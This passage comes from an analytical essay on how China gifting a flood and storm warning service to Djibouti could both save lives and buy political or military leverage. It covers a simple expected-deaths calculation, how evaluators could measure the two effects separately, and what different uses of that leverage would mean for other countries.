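which means that c must be below two-thirds. If Djibouti keeps its old methods as a backup, the average is 3 − 2c, which is better than the original one death prevented unless the service is always suspended. China could therefore have real influence, and Djiboutians could still be safer.

Evaluators could measure the two effects separately, by tracking storm deaths for one and Djibouti's votes and contracts for the other. If deaths fell and Djibouti also moved towards Chinese positions, neither finding would cancel the other.

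The effect on other countries' safety depends on how the provider uses its leverage. If China asked Djibouti to support a resolution it would otherwise have ignored, the flood warnings would be just as useful. If China asked for wider naval access to the port, the United States, which also has a base in Djibouti, might respond with more forces, and the gift would have made a military crisis more likely. A provider could also ask for help in tracing criminals or enforcing limits on dangerous AI. American control of reactor fuel helped persuade Taiwan to give up its nuclear weapons programme, which made the region safer.
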